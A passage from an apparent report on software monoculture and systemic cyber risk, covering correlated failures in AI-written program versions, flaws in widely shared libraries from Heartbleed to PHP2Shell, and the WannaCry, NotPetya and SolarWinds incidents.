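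Airbus later used diverse software in the flight controls of the A320, A330 and A340. Boeing decided against it for the 777 because keeping software teams apart would have limited their conversations with the system engineers, which help catch mistakes in the requirements. According to Littlewood and colleagues, versions did disagree in service. Some disagreements may have come from temporary hardware faults, and the software faults that manufacturers reported were not dangerous. By 2001 there were no reports of a catastrophic failure caused by a software design fault in such systems, but this record cannot be attributed to diversity alone because the aircraft had many other protections.

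The cryptocurrency network Ethereum applies the idea across machines with many owners, rather than with a voter inside one machine. Separate teams write client programs from a common specification, and each operator chooses which to run. Operators called validators put up money as a stake and vote on new blocks of transactions. A block becomes final once validators with two-thirds of the stake agree on it, so a client with less than a third can fail without stopping the process. In January 2024 a bug in the client Nethermind stopped it from processing new blocks. Fewer than a tenth of validators used it, and the network kept running while they installed a corrected version. The most popular client, Geth, then ran on about four-fifths of the network. The same bug in Geth would have left too few validators to make blocks final, and a bug that led Geth to accept an invalid block could have made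 that block final. Ethereum therefore needs a stricter limit on any one program's share than the 50% that the 2003 report proposed for operating systems.

### Versions written by AI

Coding agents, AI systems that write and test programs by themselves, have made producing extra versions much less work. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with the original specification. They used five agent systems with a total of 23 models, including versions of GPT-5 and Claude Opus, and had each model write the program in Pascal, Python and Rust. Of the 69 resulting programs, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests and were then tested on a million random inputs.

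The table compares the two experiments. The figures for pairs, and the one for three-student votes, are calculated from the published counts.

| | Students, 1986 | Coding agents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Failures of the average version, per million inputs | 702 | 387 |
| Inputs on which two or more versions failed | 1,255 | 429 |
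| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | 115 |
| Joint failures of the average pair, per million inputs | 13 | 57 |
| Most versions to fail on one input | 8 | 18 |
| Failures of the average three-version vote, per million inputs | 37 | 131 |

The agents' programs failed less often than the students' programs, and there were fewer inputs on which two or more failed. But that count includes each such input once, whether two programs failed on it or 18. The average correlation between pairs of programs was much higher for the agents, with an r of about 0.15 compared with 0.02 for the students. The published totals imply that 18 of the agents' 48 programs, spanning all three languages, failed on the same 419 inputs.

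One geometric mistake caused most of these failures. The specification required programs to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius, but many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be far larger than necessary. For example, the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1) fit inside a circle of radius 5, but the circle through all of them has a radius of 13. Ron and colleagues trace the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification, and this part was difficult but not ambiguous.

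Voting reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Of the 17,296 possible trios of programs, 11,844 never failed. Nearly all the others contained at least two of the 18 programs with the shared mistake and failed on all 419 inputs, so voting did not protect them from it. About four-fifths of the average reduction came from outvoting a single program that had failed 10,469 times, so voting worked well against an unusually bad version. Choosing a better agent would also have worked, since none of the 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex ever failed.

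A single specification could be unrepresentative. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) used 224 problems from programming contests. Twelve models, mostly smaller or older than the best then available, wrote solutions in five languages with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests. For each pair of the remaining programs that had some failures, they calculated how many standard deviations the number of shared failures was above the number expected if the programs failed independently.

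The average score was 2.04, where independence would give zero. With ten ordinary tests per problem the score cannot exceed 3, so 2.04 corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.7. This correlation cannot be compared with the values of r above, because it leaves out programs that never failed. On extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allowed, the score rose to 3.39. Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts part of the excess for any programmers, since some tests are harder than others. But two programs from the same LLM shared more failures than two from different LLMs, raising the score by 0.36 on ordinary inputs and 0.78 on extreme ones. Changing the language reduced shared failures a little, and changing the prompt made almost no difference.

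The researchers also examined about 650 faulty programs by hand and found that failures on different inputs often had the same cause. In one problem about positions on a grid, 34 programs failed in 16 patterns. Most made the same mistake of relying on overall quantities, such as the grid's dimensions, without checking where the values lay.

Voting raised the average reliability score from 0.88 for one program to 0.90 for three and 0.91 for five, which was 43% and 44% of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, the share fell to 27% with three versions and 24% with five. The least correlated pair of models, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 59% with three versions and 69% with five, so choosing models carefully can recover more of the benefit. But no combination was more reliable than GPT-OSS alone, which scored 0.98. The best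 mixture, GPT-OSS and GPT-4.1-mini, scored 0.97.

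## Flaws in open-source libraries that everyone uses, from Heartbleed to Log4Shell and after

Competing software products usually share code, even when their developers work independently. The developers download ready-made parts, called libraries, for tasks such as encrypting a connection or keeping a log, and they often pick the same ones. Most of these libraries are open source, meaning anyone may read, copy and use the code. Few companies see a reason to write their own encryption library when a good one is free, so a single project can end up inside thousands of otherwise unrelated products.

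### Direct and transitive dependencies

A library that a developer adds to a program is a direct dependency. That library usually needs other libraries, which need others in turn, and these are the program's transitive dependencies. Tools called package managers fetch them all automatically. If a program has 10 direct dependencies, each of which needs 3 more, and each of those needs another 3, the program contains 130 libraries, of which the developer chose 10.

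Long dependency chains can put a moderately popular library in nearly every program. Suppose 2% of all components use a certain logging library. If a program contains 130 components, and each one's use of the library is independent of the others, the chance that at least one uses it is 1 − 0.98^130, or about 93%. Real chains overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a library that few developers choose can still reach most finished programs. The organisation that buys such a program is even further removed from the library and rarely gets a list of the program's components.

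### Heartbleed

OpenSSL is a library that encrypts connections, including those to websites whose addresses begin with "https". In 2012 it gained a feature called the heartbeat, which keeps an idle connection open. One computer sends a short piece of text and states its length, and the other sends the same text back.

OpenSSL did not check a message's stated length against the text it had received. If someone sent one byte but claimed to have sent 64 kilobytes, OpenSSL sent back that byte and whatever followed it in the server's memory, up to 64 kilobytes in total. The extra data could include other users' passwords, the tokens that keep people logged in, or the site's private key, which would let an attacker impersonate the site. Attackers could repeat the request as often as they liked. Randomizing the memory layout did little to help, because they didn't need to know any addresses. The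 fix made OpenSSL discard any message whose stated length was too long.

A Google engineer and a Finnish security company found Heartbleed independently, and OpenSSL published the fix on 7 April 2014. Between 24% and 55% of the HTTPS servers among the million most popular sites were vulnerable at first, including 44 of the top 100 sites. The range is wide because nobody had scanned for the flaw before the announcement. Many of the other servers were safe because they ran Microsoft's encryption software or a version of OpenSSL too old to have the heartbeat feature.

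The largest sites patched quickly. According to lecture notes from NYU, one early scan found only 5 of the top 100 still vulnerable, and a later one found none above rank 689. The rest of the internet was slower. Kudelski Security (2014) scanned every public internet address on four consecutive days, starting three days after the announcement, and found that the number of vulnerable HTTPS machines fell 17%, from 1.76 million to 1.47 million. Patching levelled off after about two weeks, and 3% of the top million sites were still vulnerable after two months.

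Installing the Heartbleed fix did not protect private keys that had already been stolen. A site whose key might have leaked also had to get a new certificate, the document that confirms the key belongs to the site, and revoke the old one. *Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations* (2014) reports that weeks after the announcement, owners had not replaced 67% of the vulnerable Extended Validation certificates, which require the strictest identity checks, and 88% had not been revoked.

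OpenSSL had one full-time developer, a few volunteers, and about $2,000 a year in donations. After Heartbleed, a dozen technology companies each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to OpenSSL and similar projects.

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a library that Java programs use to record events, such as a failed login and the name the visitor typed. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation. Log4j's lookups feature replaces marked expressions in a text with current values, such as the version of Java in use. In 2013 the maintainers added a lookup that could fetch Java objects by name, including from other computers.

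Log4j followed lookup instructions in the messages it recorded, as well as in its own settings. Anyone who could get text into the log, for example by typing it into a login form, could make the server contact a computer they chose. That computer could answer with a reference to Java code, which the server would download and run. Newer versions of Java blocked the simplest form of this attack, but others remained. The text could also pass from a public website to an internal machine that logged it later, so a server without its own internet connection was not necessarily safe.

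The lookup worked as its designers had intended, as did the debugging mode in sendmail that let the Morris worm in. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the danger on 24 November 2021, and it became public on 9 December. Apache released a fix the next day, but it was incomplete, and three more releases followed by the end of the month.

Google's open-source researchers first counted more than 35,000 Java packages affected by the Log4j flaw, over 8% of the packages on Maven Central, the main public store. Counting only packages that depended on the flawed part of Log4j reduced this to about 17,000, or 4%. More than 80% of the packages in the first count used Log4j only through other packages, and most of these were five levels away from it. Each project in such a chain typically waits for the one below it to release a corrected version. An operating system usually keeps one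 copy of OpenSSL for the whole machine, so one update fixes most programs, but Java programs generally include their own copies of Log4j, and a company has to find them all before it can update them.

Attackers moved faster than defenders. The security company Check Point counted more than 800,000 attempts to exploit Log4Shell in the first three days. Lanterman (2022) quotes someone interviewed for the official inquiry, who recalled that nobody in the industry slept that weekend because they were trying to patch millions of servers. Ten days after the disclosure, the security company Wiz and the consultancy EY estimated that organisations had patched an average of 45% of their vulnerable cloud systems.

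The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and industry experts that the Department of Homeland Security set up in February 2022, investigated the Log4j flaw in its first inquiry. Its *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* describes Log4j as a library that developers had built into "millions of systems". Industrial Cyber's *CSRB report not aware of any significant Log4j-based attacks* reported that the board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used the flaw. Attackers did break into individual organisations, including the Belgian defence ministry, but less often than many experts had predicted. The board also found that few organisations had been able to respond at the speed required. One US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response, roughly 16 years of work for one person.

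The board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for a decade or longer. Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, counted about 300 million downloads of Log4j in 2025, and roughly 13% were vulnerable versions. Automated tools download the same package repeatedly, so the share of running programs with the flaw could be quite different.

### The React flaw of December 2025

React is a library for building web pages, and its newer versions can do part of that work on the server. On 3 December 2025, its maintainers announced that the server code rebuilt data from visitors' browsers without checking it properly, which let an attacker run code on the server with a single web request. Next.js, a popular set of tools for building websites, includes React's server code, so a new Next.js site was vulnerable before its developer had added anything.

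Wiz found vulnerable versions in 39% of the cloud environments it examined. Many older React sites were safe because they used the library only in the browser. Amazon saw attacks from groups linked to China within hours of the announcement, and Microsoft later counted several hundred compromised machines. On 5 December the internet company Cloudflare, while changing its filters to protect customers from the flaw, caused an outage of about 25 minutes at sites that carried about 28% of its web traffic.

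### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Websites depend on PHP, a programming language, in the same way they depend on shared libraries, and roughly 70% of them run on it. On 21 October 2026, PHP's maintainers released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take over a server without logging in. *PHP Security Flaws Highlight Potential Systemic Risk Aggregation for Cyber Insurers* (Howard, 2026) cites a warning from CyberCube that PHP is also built into products whose owners cannot repair it and may not know it is there.

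According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, the security company Calif used the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol to find one of the two critical PHP flaws, and Wiz independently found both. Maintainers, security companies and OpenAI then spent two months preparing fixes and protections in secret. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) describes how they nearly kept the flaws secret until the release. But Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, and several programs for exploiting the flaws were circulating about twelve hours before the fixes came out, according to reports collected in *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026).

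Many websites shut down as a precaution. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that Japanese banks went offline, and that Cloudflare had counted millions of attempted attacks while German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of none that had worked. Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, reported that experts said the publicly available attack programs mostly worked only under ideal laboratory conditions. For an attack to work, several consecutive requests had to reach the same process on the server, and on a busy site other visitors' requests got in between. Shriki, Dorfman and colleagues of Wiz (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, saw that one attack program got through its first stage every time but then failed to find the memory addresses it needed, because the memory layout was randomized.

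The first confirmed successful attacks came within days. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign against firewalls that contained PHP. The security company Dream attributed the campaign to a Chinese group. The attackers listed about 19,000 firewalls on the internet, narrowed them down by version and country to 240 that their custom program could attack, and broke into 24. They also needed a second flaw, in Linux, to gain full control. On 22 of the firewalls, they only installed a way to return later. They went further on the other two, which appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government.

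### Why the known harm stayed small

| Flaw | Exposure | What an attacker needed | Known harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed, 2014 | 24% to 55% of popular HTTPS servers | Many requests, then a search through whatever came back | Thefts at a few organisations |
| Log4Shell, 2021 | Millions of systems | A text that a vulnerable program would log | Scattered break-ins |
| React, 2025 | 39% of cloud environments examined | One web request | Several hundred machines |
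| PHP, 2026 | About 70% of websites, before patching | A program tailored to the target | 24 firewalls by the end of October |

The worst theft linked to Heartbleed took 4.5 million patients' records from an American hospital company. That was a serious breach, but far smaller than access to half the popular web might have allowed. Slammer stopped cash machines and flights by infecting only 75,000 computers, and the outage at CDK Global cost car dealers about $1 billion although it affected only one supplier's customers.

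Fast patching explains some of this. Shriki and colleagues found that the number of organisations with an exposed, vulnerable PHP server fell by 47.9% in about a week, and the number of such machines by 67%. But if victims had been proportional to vulnerable machines, a third of the potential damage would have remained. Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) put the number of servers without the update at nearly 30 million two weeks after the release. The 24 known victims are less than one in a million of those. Counting machines understates the value of patching, though, since the owners of the most valuable targets tend to patch first, as the largest sites did with Heartbleed.

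The effort needed for each victim explains more. When Cloudflare invited the public to use Heartbleed to steal a private key from a test server, the first person to succeed had sent about 2.5 million requests. With Log4Shell, products logged different things in different places, so an attack that worked on one often failed on another. The React flaw, by contrast, was easy to exploit. Scans found between about 77,000 and 165,000 vulnerable internet addresses, depending on the method, and several hundred machines were compromised, or a few in every thousand. That is over a thousand times the rate for PHP, even allowing for considerable error in both counts. Yet nobody turned the React flaw into an outbreak like Slammer's either, so low effort per victim is not enough to cause one.

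Some of the harm may be unknown. Heartbleed requests left no trace in a server's ordinary logs, and the Cyber Safety Review Board relied on what organisations chose to tell it. After the PHP flaws, the ratings agency AM Best warned that attackers might wait before acting, as the intruders in the 22 firewalls seem to have planned to do. A great deal of espionage could have gone unnoticed, but a failure of hospitals or banks could not, so the finding of limited harm is much firmer for disruption than for theft.

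The security specialist Adrian Sanabria gave a simpler explanation for PHP, saying "We lucked out" because the flaws turned out to be so hard to exploit. Four cases are too few to show how large a part luck played. If each flaw had a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of escaping all four would be about 6%. If the chance was 20%, that probability would be about 41%, so the record is compatible with a substantial risk each time.

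The total should also count the work and downtime caused by the response, including the 33,000 hours at one department, Cloudflare's outage and the time Japanese banks spent offline. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked whether the security industry had overreacted in October. At the time, a bank could not tell whether a working attack program would appear in an hour or in a month, and a day offline does less damage than a stolen customer database.

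### When AI finds the flaws

A flaw in a shared library is worth finding early because one repair protects everyone who installs it. AI systems now find many such flaws. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* reports that in one run an automated system validated 948 flaws in the core of Linux and wrote patches for them, at a cost of $1.2 million, or about $1,270 each. Each flaw would let an intruder with limited access take full control, as the firewall attackers needed to do.

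Repair has not kept up with discovery. When OpenAI started its Patch the Planet programme in June 2026, it said that its models found flaws faster than defenders could fix them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with Patch the Planet and full GPT-5.5-Cyber release* (2026). A small group of maintainers has to check that each reported flaw is real and that the patch breaks nothing. The programme's security engineers review findings before passing them on, which OpenAI presents as a way to reduce the maintainers' work.

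Suppose defenders find a given flaw at an average rate of d per year and attackers at a rate of a. The chance that defenders find it first is d/(d + a), so if AI makes both sides ten times faster, this chance does not change. But defenders then need time to prepare a fix, and the chance that attackers find the flaw during a preparation time of f years is

1 − e^(−af)

If attackers would need ten years on average to find a flaw, the chance that they find it during two months of secret preparation is about 1.7%. If AI reduces the ten years to one, the chance rises to about 15%. Calif and Wiz independently found the same critical PHP flaw, which shows that such rediscovery happens, though both were defenders. The formula also leaves out leaks, which become more likely as more people take part in the preparation.

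The defenders would have to finish in about six days to bring the risk back to 1.7%. They would have less time to test the fix, and a badly tested fix for a widely used library can cause an incident even without an attacker.

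## WannaCry and NotPetya in 2017

In 2017 attackers twice turned a flaw in Windows into a fast outbreak that spread by itself, which nobody did with Heartbleed or Log4Shell. WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, appeared on 12 May. NotPetya, which looked like another ransom program but destroyed data, followed on 27 June. Both used the same leaked attack program but reached their victims by different routes, so comparing them helps separate the effects of monoculture from those of interconnection.

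### The leaked exploit

The US National Security Agency had developed an exploit (a program that takes advantage of a flaw) called EternalBlue for the part of Windows that shares files and printers between computers. It sent malformed file-sharing requests that caused a buffer overflow in the core of Windows, and could then run any code there. It needed no password, and the user did not have to click on anything.

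Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the exploit a month later. WannaCry arrived 59 days after the patch and NotPetya 105 days after it, so administrators had more than twice as long to prepare as they had before Code Red or Blaster.

Most home computers installed the patch automatically, but many organisations did not. England's National Health Service (NHS) is the best-documented example. According to *Investigation* (2017) by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, the NHS's technology agency advised hospitals on 17 March and again on 28 April to install the patch. It could not order them to, and the health department had no formal way to check whether they had. The agency had inspected computer security at 88 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services, and all 88 had failed.

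Most of the NHS devices that WannaCry infected ran Windows 7, for which a patch was available. Many people instead blamed Windows XP, an older version that Microsoft no longer supported. XP still ran on about 5% of NHS computers and equipment, including scanners that only the manufacturer could update.

### WannaCry and the kill switch

WannaCry searched each infected computer's network and random internet addresses for machines that accepted file-sharing connections. It copied itself to any that lacked the patch, encrypted their files and demanded $300 in bitcoin. The worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries.

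Each copy of WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address before encrypting anything, and quit if it received an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the worm's code on the first day. Nobody owned it, so he registered it, hoping to count the infections. New copies then received an answer and quit. The worm's author may have added the check to detect researchers' test systems, some of which answer requests to any address.

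The kill switch prevented a great deal of damage, although it did not repair the flaw and could not help machines that had no way to reach the address. Of the 34 trusts the worm locked out of their devices, 29 were in two regions, and NHS England believes this is because those regions were infected earlier in the day. Officials later found 21 more trusts whose systems had tried to contact the address but had not been locked. Some of these trusts had probably been infected after Hutchins disabled the worm, although others may only have been investigating it.

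### Harm to the health service

Besides the 34 locked-out trusts, at least 46 others reported disruption. Some had switched off their email and other systems as a precaution because they had received no central advice. Others relied on records held by an infected trust, or had disconnected from the network that joined all NHS sites. More trusts therefore lost services through their own precautions or their links to other trusts than through serious infection.

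The worm also locked devices at 595 family doctors' practices, and five trusts had to send emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of about 19,500 after adding follow-up appointments at the usual rate.

*A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) used daily hospital records to compare infected trusts with the rest. During the week of the attack, the infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients and cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. The lost activity was worth £5.9 million. Deaths in emergency departments did not rise, though the researchers call this a crude measure of harm to patients.

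Across England, hospital activity did not fall significantly, partly because other hospitals treated patients whom the infected ones could not. Ghafur and colleagues calculate that if WannaCry had infected every trust equally badly, the lost activity would have been worth £35 million, six times the actual loss. Harm to patients could have grown by more than that, because no unaffected hospital would have been nearby to take them.

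The health department itself estimated that lost services, including those of family doctors, cost £19 million, and that technical work to recover data and restore systems cost another £73 million. The department assumed that the attack had disrupted 1% of services, whereas Ghafur and colleagues measured the disruption.

### How NotPetya spread

NotPetya began with M.E.Doc, a program that many businesses in Ukraine used to file their taxes. Officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, broke into the company that made it and used its update system to send malicious code to customers, whose computers accepted it as a normal update. Microsoft's March patch made no difference at this stage, because the attackers did not need a flaw in Windows to get in.

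Once on a computer, NotPetya searched the computer's memory for passwords with a version of Mimikatz, a tool hackers already used. Windows keeps login details in memory so that people do not have to retype them for every service. If an administrator had logged in to repair the computer, their details could still be there. NotPetya used the details it found to start copies of itself on other computers through ordinary Windows tools for remote administration.

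The EternalBlue exploit gave NotPetya a second way to spread. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) points out that NotPetya could use the exploit to enter an unpatched computer, steal passwords there and use them to enter patched computers. Many companies had flat networks, in which nearly every computer could connect to every other, so one administrator password was enough to reach them all.

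Suppose a company has 40,000 computers on a flat network and has patched 99.5% of them. WannaCry could infect only the remaining 200. Suppose also that a random 1% of all the computers hold a password that works throughout the company. There is about an 87% chance (1 − 0.99^200) that at least one of the 200 unpatched computers holds such a password, which NotPetya could use to infect all 40,000.

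NotPetya then encrypted the index that Windows needs to find files on a disk and displayed a demand for $300. Paying was useless because NotPetya, unlike real ransomware, kept no record that would let the attackers unlock each victim's files.

### Maersk and Merck

NotPetya searched the networks an infected computer was connected to, rather than probing random internet addresses as WannaCry did. A company far from Ukraine was therefore at risk only if it was linked to an infected network. For many multinationals, the link was a small Ukrainian office that used M.E.Doc.

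The Danish shipping company Maersk (2017) told investors that NotPetya had entered through Ukrainian tax software. Its ships remained under control, but its container line, port terminals and freight business lost their systems. Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 personal computers in ten days, while staff handled bookings and cargo by hand. Crosignani and colleagues report that volumes fell by only 20%. Maersk expected the attack to cost $200 million to $300 million, mostly in lost business, and the final figure was about $300 million.

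Maersk had about 150 copies of the directory that controlled who could log in to its network, and each copy updated the others. The journalist Andy Greenberg reported in Wired in 2018 that NotPetya erased every copy except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The copies protected Maersk against the failure of a single server, but they all ran the same software on the same network.

At the American drug company Merck, NotPetya infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds and more than 40,000 in all, according to SecurityWeek's *Court Rules in Favor of Merck in $1.4 Billion Insurance Claim*. No administrator could have responded in that time. The attack stopped manufacturing, research and sales.

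Merck's *2017 Form 10-K*, its annual report to American regulators, lists $260 million in lost sales and $330 million in other costs that year, of which insurance had paid $45 million. Merck later reported another $150 million in lost sales for 2018, bringing the total to $740 million before insurance. Merck also borrowed vaccine doses from a US government stockpile, which delayed about $125 million of sales from 2017 to 2018.

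In court, however, Merck put its losses at $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, arguing that their policies excluded acts of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected this argument in 2023, when about $700 million of cover was still in dispute. McGuireWoods (2024), a law firm, reported that the two sides settled a few days before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Neither side published the amount.

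The British advertising group WPP lost only about $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute partly to its systems not being fully integrated. An advertising agency can also work without computers more easily than a port or a vaccine factory can, so separate networks may not explain the whole difference.

NotPetya also hit organizations that had no office in Ukraine. Heritage Valley, a hospital group in Pennsylvania, lost its most important medical systems for about a week. NotPetya had also hit Nuance, a supplier of dictation software, and Heritage Valley later sued the company, alleging that the malware had arrived through a network connection between them.

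### The $10 billion estimate

Greenberg's article also popularized the usual estimate of NotPetya's total cost, more than $10 billion. He attributed the figure to a White House assessment, which Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, had confirmed to him. The government did not publish the calculation, and its official statement in February 2018 mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). By 2020 CyberScoop was treating Greenberg's minimum as a maximum, describing the cost as "as much as $10 billion".

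Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker and doctoral researcher, added up the publicly known losses in an article for the Irregular Warfare Initiative and reached $4.9 billion. He counted Merck's insurance claims instead of the losses in its accounts, and used a $1 billion loss for FedEx, although Crosignani and colleagues found a reported loss of $400 million. The table shows the effect of using the lower figures for these two companies.

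| Victim | Johansmeyer's count | With lower figures for Merck and FedEx |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $1.7 billion | $0.74 billion |
| FedEx | $1.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Ukraine | $0.56 billion | $0.56 billion |
| Maersk | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| Other named companies | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Total | $4.9 billion | $3.3 billion |

Two other sources support the lower total. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020) put the combined losses of Heritage Valley, FedEx's subsidiary and a large American drug company, evidently Merck, at nearly $1 billion. Johansmeyer's figures for FedEx and Merck alone come to $2.7 billion. The Cyentia Institute's *Information Risk Insights Study* (2020), which used a commercial database of reported losses, counted $3.5 billion for NotPetya.

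The estimate of Ukraine's losses is also poorly supported. Johansmeyer's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* traces it to a Ukrainian finance minister, who gave 0.5% of the country's yearly output as his "boldest" assumption. Even if the estimate is right, Ukraine bore no more than about 17% of the known losses, although the security company ESET found about three-quarters of the infections there. The largest losses fell on a few multinationals elsewhere.

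The public record therefore supports direct losses of roughly $3 billion to $5 billion. Private companies, hospitals and Russian firms had little obligation to disclose their losses, so the true total could be much higher. The $10 billion figure is possible, but nobody outside the government can check it, and it is unclear whether the figure includes losses passed on to other companies.

### Losses passed on to customers

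Crosignani and colleagues tried to measure those knock-on losses. They searched company filings and more than 4,500 newspaper articles and identified eight listed companies that NotPetya hit directly, including Maersk, Merck and FedEx. They then used a database of business relationships to identify 233 customers and 320 suppliers of those companies.

They then compared each customer's profits before and after the attack with those of similar firms that did not buy from the eight. The estimated effect is

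(change in customers' profits) − (change in similar firms' profits)

with profits measured as a share of each firm's assets. Subtracting the second change removes anything that affected the whole industry, such as a rise in fuel prices. For example, a manufacturer that shipped its goods with Maersk might be compared with one of similar size that used another line. Neither had chosen its shipping company for its tax software in Ukraine, so the attack is a plausible explanation for any difference between them.

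Customers' profits, measured as a share of assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points compared with the similar firms. That is about a quarter of the typical firm's profits, but the estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 2.5 points. Neither the eight companies' suppliers nor the customers' own customers had a statistically significant loss.

The damage depended on whether a customer had alternative suppliers. Customers with at most four suppliers in the affected company's industry lost 2.9 points, while those with five or more had no measurable loss. Customers used their cash and bank credit to get through the disruption without cutting jobs or investment. Within six months, they had also found 13% to 15% more new suppliers in the affected industries than the comparison firms had.

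Crosignani and colleagues estimate the customers' total loss at $7.3 billion, four times the $1.8 billion that the eight companies reported. This ratio is much less reliable than the finding that customers lost money. The study's summary figures imply that the customers earned about $560 billion a year, and 1.3% of that is $7.3 billion. But the study measured a fall in earnings equal to 1.3% of assets, not 1.3% of earnings. The customers had assets of about $9.1 trillion, so their loss would be $118 billion, which is not believable for an attack that stopped eight companies for a few weeks.

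The statistical comparison gives every customer equal weight, but the largest quarter owned about 80% of the assets and may have lost proportionally much less. Some of the comparison firms may have gained sales that the customers lost, which would make the loss to the economy smaller than the estimated effect. The study is good evidence that knock-on losses were substantial, but it does not establish that they were four times the direct losses.

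### What would have changed the outcome

Two ordinary precautions, installing the March patch and managing firewalls to block the worm's connections, would each have protected an NHS trust from WannaCry infection. The National Audit Office found that firewalls would have worked even for unpatched machines. A single exploit could work in 100 countries because of monoculture, and it still worked in May because patches were installed late. Patching would have been far cheaper and more effective than adding a second operating system. Faster central advice might also have prevented disruption at some of the 46 trusts that had no serious infection.

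Patching would have done less against NotPetya, because it would have closed one of the routes NotPetya used between computers but not its entry through the tax program M.E.Doc or its use of stolen passwords. A company with a Ukrainian office could have limited the damage by keeping that office on a separate network and by not using administrator passwords that worked everywhere. Backups disconnected from the network would have shortened the recovery. These measures would have done much less for businesses inside Ukraine, where M.E.Doc was itself a monoculture.

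NotPetya also depended on the Windows monoculture. It could not run on other systems, so a second platform could have kept some essential work going. Customers of Maersk and Merck had no control over those companies' networks, but they could buy from more than one supplier.

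## Supply-chain compromises, from SolarWinds in 2020 to the package worms of 2026

NotPetya reached its first victims through an update to a Ukrainian tax program. Security specialists call this a supply-chain compromise, an attack that reaches its victims through a supplier's product, update or service. Over the next nine years, attackers did the same through suppliers with many more users, from SolarWinds, a Texan maker of network software, to volunteers whose code is in millions of projects.

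### Why a supplier's update reaches so many

Attackers who break into a software supplier can use its updates to reach its customers, instead of finding a separate way into each one. The supplier signs each update with a secret key, and the customer's computer checks the signature before installing the update. A valid signature shows that the update came from the supplier and has not been changed since it was signed. If attackers add their code before the supplier signs the update, the update will still pass the check.

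Many computers then install the update automatically, a practice that protects them well against ordinary flaws. The program may also have high privileges. Network monitoring software often holds passwords for the machines on the network, and remote repair software can install programs on all the computers it manages. Attackers who control such software may not need to exploit any other flaw.

### SolarWinds

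About 33,000 organisations used SolarWinds' Orion software to monitor their networks. Intruders were inside SolarWinds' own network by January 2019, and the company never established how they got in. That autumn they added harmless code to an Orion release, apparently to test whether anyone would notice.

In February 2020 the intruders installed a program on the server that compiled Orion's source code into the software that customers run. Their program checked every second whether a build had started. When one had, it replaced a single source file with a version containing a back door, then restored the original once the compiler had finished, so developers who read the source code afterwards saw nothing unusual. SolarWinds signed the compiled software and began releasing it in late March as a normal update.

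The back door did nothing on a customer's computer for about two weeks, long enough to outlast most tests of a new update. It then looked for security tools that might detect it and sent the attackers the name of the customer's network, hidden in what looked like routine requests for internet addresses. The attackers used these names to choose their targets. They ignored most customers or switched the back door off, but they installed more tools, stole passwords and read email on the networks they wanted.

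SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed the code. According to the White House, the attackers went on to exploit nine federal agencies and about 100 companies, or roughly 0.6% of those exposed. The US government blamed the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. One of the victims, the security company FireEye, discovered the back door in December 2020 after noticing that someone had registered a second phone to an employee's account.

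Spies limit the number of victims because one discovery can end their access everywhere. If each organisation they exploit has an independent 1% chance of noticing, the chance that none notices is 37% for 100 organisations and about 0.004% for 1,000. A spy who wants access to only a few government departments therefore has a strong reason not to exploit the other 17,900 customers.

This restraint kept the losses low. The risk analysis companies BitSight and Kovrr estimated insured losses at $90 million, but this probably leaves out much of the loss to government agencies, which were among the main targets and don't usually buy such insurance. The attackers could instead have erased data on many of the 18,000 networks, as another Russian agency had done to its victims with NotPetya. The damage depended more on the attackers' aims than on how many customers had installed the update.

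### Kaseya and MOVEit

Extortionists have to reveal themselves to get paid, so once an attack begins they gain little from secrecy and want to reach as many victims as they can before anyone reacts. On 2 July 2021, the start of a holiday weekend in the United States, the criminal group REvil attacked servers running Kaseya's VSA, a program that computer service firms used to manage their clients' machines. REvil exploited flaws in the firms' servers, then used the servers to send clients ransomware labelled as a "hot-fix", without needing to enter Kaseya's build system. The ransomware ran from VSA's working folder, which Kaseya had told users to exempt from antivirus scans.

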